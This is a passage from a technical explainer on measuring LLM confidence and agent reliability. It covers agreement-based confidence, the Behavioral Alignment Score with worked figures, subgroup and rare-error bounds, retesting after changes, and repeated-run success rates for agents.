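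The AUROC was 0.656 on multiple-choice questions, 0.680 on maths and 0.963 on prompts that set a constraint. The last figure is less useful than it looks because the software grouped those samples by whether they met the constraint, which is also how it graded them. A developer who can run that check can reject failing answers directly.

The researchers also tried repairing answers by asking the model again, this time to reason step by step. Repairing every answer gave 100% accuracy, while repairing only those whose samples disagreed gave 92.3% and used 22.5% fewer tokens. The researchers acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning may account for part of the gain. The figures also look too good. Accuracy would reach 92.3% if repair corrected all 61 wrong answers among the 99 whose samples disagreed and left the 40 unanimous errors alone. Reaching 100% would require every model to get every multiple-choice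 question right, although GPT-4o mini initially got only 60% of them. Developers should measure repair on their own graded questions before relying on it.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, proposed the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) to measure how well confidence supports a choice between answering and withholding. A user with risk threshold t accepts an answer if its confidence s is at least t. The user gains 1 if the answer is right, loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong and gets 0 if it is withheld. A wrong answer therefore costs 1 when t is 0.5 and 9 when t is 0.9. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the score for one answer:

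right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

The BAS is the mean score over all answers. Its expected value is highest when the confidence equals the true probability of being right. A wrong answer scores −0.50 at a confidence of 0.7, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. At 1.0 the formula gives minus infinity, so the researchers cap confidence at 0.9999, where a wrong answer scores −8.21.

This makes a raw agreement rate risky to use as a confidence score. In the test by Arana and colleagues, 90.5% of the 421 unanimous answers were right. Giving each of those answers the capped confidence of 0.9999 would produce a BAS of 0.12. Giving each a confidence of 0.905 instead would raise the BAS to 0.68 without changing any answer. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports large negative BAS scores for sampling-based confidence in AI agents, because that confidence was close to its maximum on runs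 that failed.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, asking each for an answer and a stated confidence at temperature zero. BAS was positive for every model on MedQA (0.39 to 0.76) and negative for every model on SimpleQA (−0.48 to −3.86). On AIME, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had similar expected calibration errors (52.8% and 54.8%) but different BAS values (−3.81 and −1.42). Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

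They also fitted an isotonic mapping on separate SimpleQA questions. The table uses figures from Wu and colleagues, and its last column shows the BAS each model would get if the confidence for every answer equaled the model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | BAS before | BAS after | One confidence for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
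| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The mapping removed the penalty for overconfidence and cut the expected calibration error to between 1.5% and 6.0%. But the last two columns are almost the same, so the mapped confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Withholding every answer would have scored 0.

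BAS depends on the cap and on giving every risk threshold equal weight. A developer who knows how heavily to penalize an error can use the matching value of t instead. In the 200-question example, 114 accepted answers were right and 6 were wrong. At t = 0.9, the penalty for each error is 9, so the average gain per question is (114 − 6 × 9)/200 = 0.30. At t = 0.95, the penalty is 19 and the total gain is zero, so the rule is no better than withholding every answer.

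### Rare severe errors and subgroups

An overall error rate counts a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose equally. Showing that the rate of dangerous errors is below one in 1,000 requires 2,995 accepted answers with no such error, and more if the answers come from related documents. Lonkar suggests including extra examples of rare, high-stakes cases and then reweighting the results to match how often those cases occur in use. Another option is to send every answer in such cases to a person, whatever its score.

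Good results on common questions can hide poor results on others. Suppose that of the 120 accepted answers, 100 are in English with 2 wrong and 20 are in Spanish with 4 wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but the rate for Spanish is 20%, with a 95% upper bound of 40%. The developer could withhold Spanish answers until it has graded enough of them to set a separate threshold. With several subgroups or types of error, separate 95% bounds don't give 95% confidence that all of them hold, so a Bonferroni correction applies here too.

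### Retesting after a change

The mix of questions can change even if the system doesn't. If half of the accepted answers after release are in Spanish, the same two error rates produce an overall error rate of 11% instead of 5%. Reweighting the test results can correct for a known change in the mix, but it can't provide an error rate for a kind of question the test didn't include.

Lonkar treats any change to the model, prompt, preprocessing or threshold as a new version that has to qualify again. He recommends first running the new version in shadow mode, where its outputs affect nothing, and keeping the last approved version ready. A comparison of the old and new versions is more precise when both run on the same questions. For agents, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successful runs on each task under two settings, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test,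 a standard test for paired results.

A developer who adjusts the system after each retest gradually fits it to the test questions, so some questions should stay unused until the final check.

After release, a shift in the share of answers that pass the threshold can show that something has changed, but not whether accuracy has improved. If an update makes a model repeat its errors more consistently, more answers will pass and the system will appear more confident. Regularly grading a random sample of accepted answers would reveal this problem.

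### Why agents need repeated successes

An agent that books travel or updates a database takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time. Average success over many tasks doesn't show whether the agent can succeed repeatedly on the same task. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 of 20 independent runs.

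*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the fifth-highest average success rate, at 58.3%. It succeeded on all 20 runs for 46.9% of tasks, second only to Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. If Astra had had the same 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. It must therefore have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and usually failed on others. Four models in the table have a much larger gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time.

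| Model | At least one success in 20 runs | Success on all 20 runs (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

The figures for all 20 runs are estimates and probably a little high. GPT-5.2 actually succeeded on every run for 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The estimate appears to raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 0.36.

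The right measure depends on how the agent will be used. If a person or a test can pick out the successful run, one success may be enough, as when an agent proposes fixes for a program. An agent that pays invoices without supervision has to succeed every time. Comparisons also have to use the same number of runs, since three successes in a row are more likely than 20.

Repeating a task can also show that failures are persistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, gave agents three attempts at each task. On one class of tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task, and the best agent did so on 11.1% of tasks.

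*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, criticises the common practice of reporting average success from a single run. Even if a task succeeds in 20 out of 20 runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 86%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the true success rate may still be above zero when none of the observed runs succeed.

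Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money, since even successful runs are harder to audit for compliance when the actions vary. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with more of them where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. It also counts attempts at prohibited actions, including those that a safeguard blocked. It reports each measure separately instead of combining them into one score, and calls for setting a minimum for each before the runs begin.
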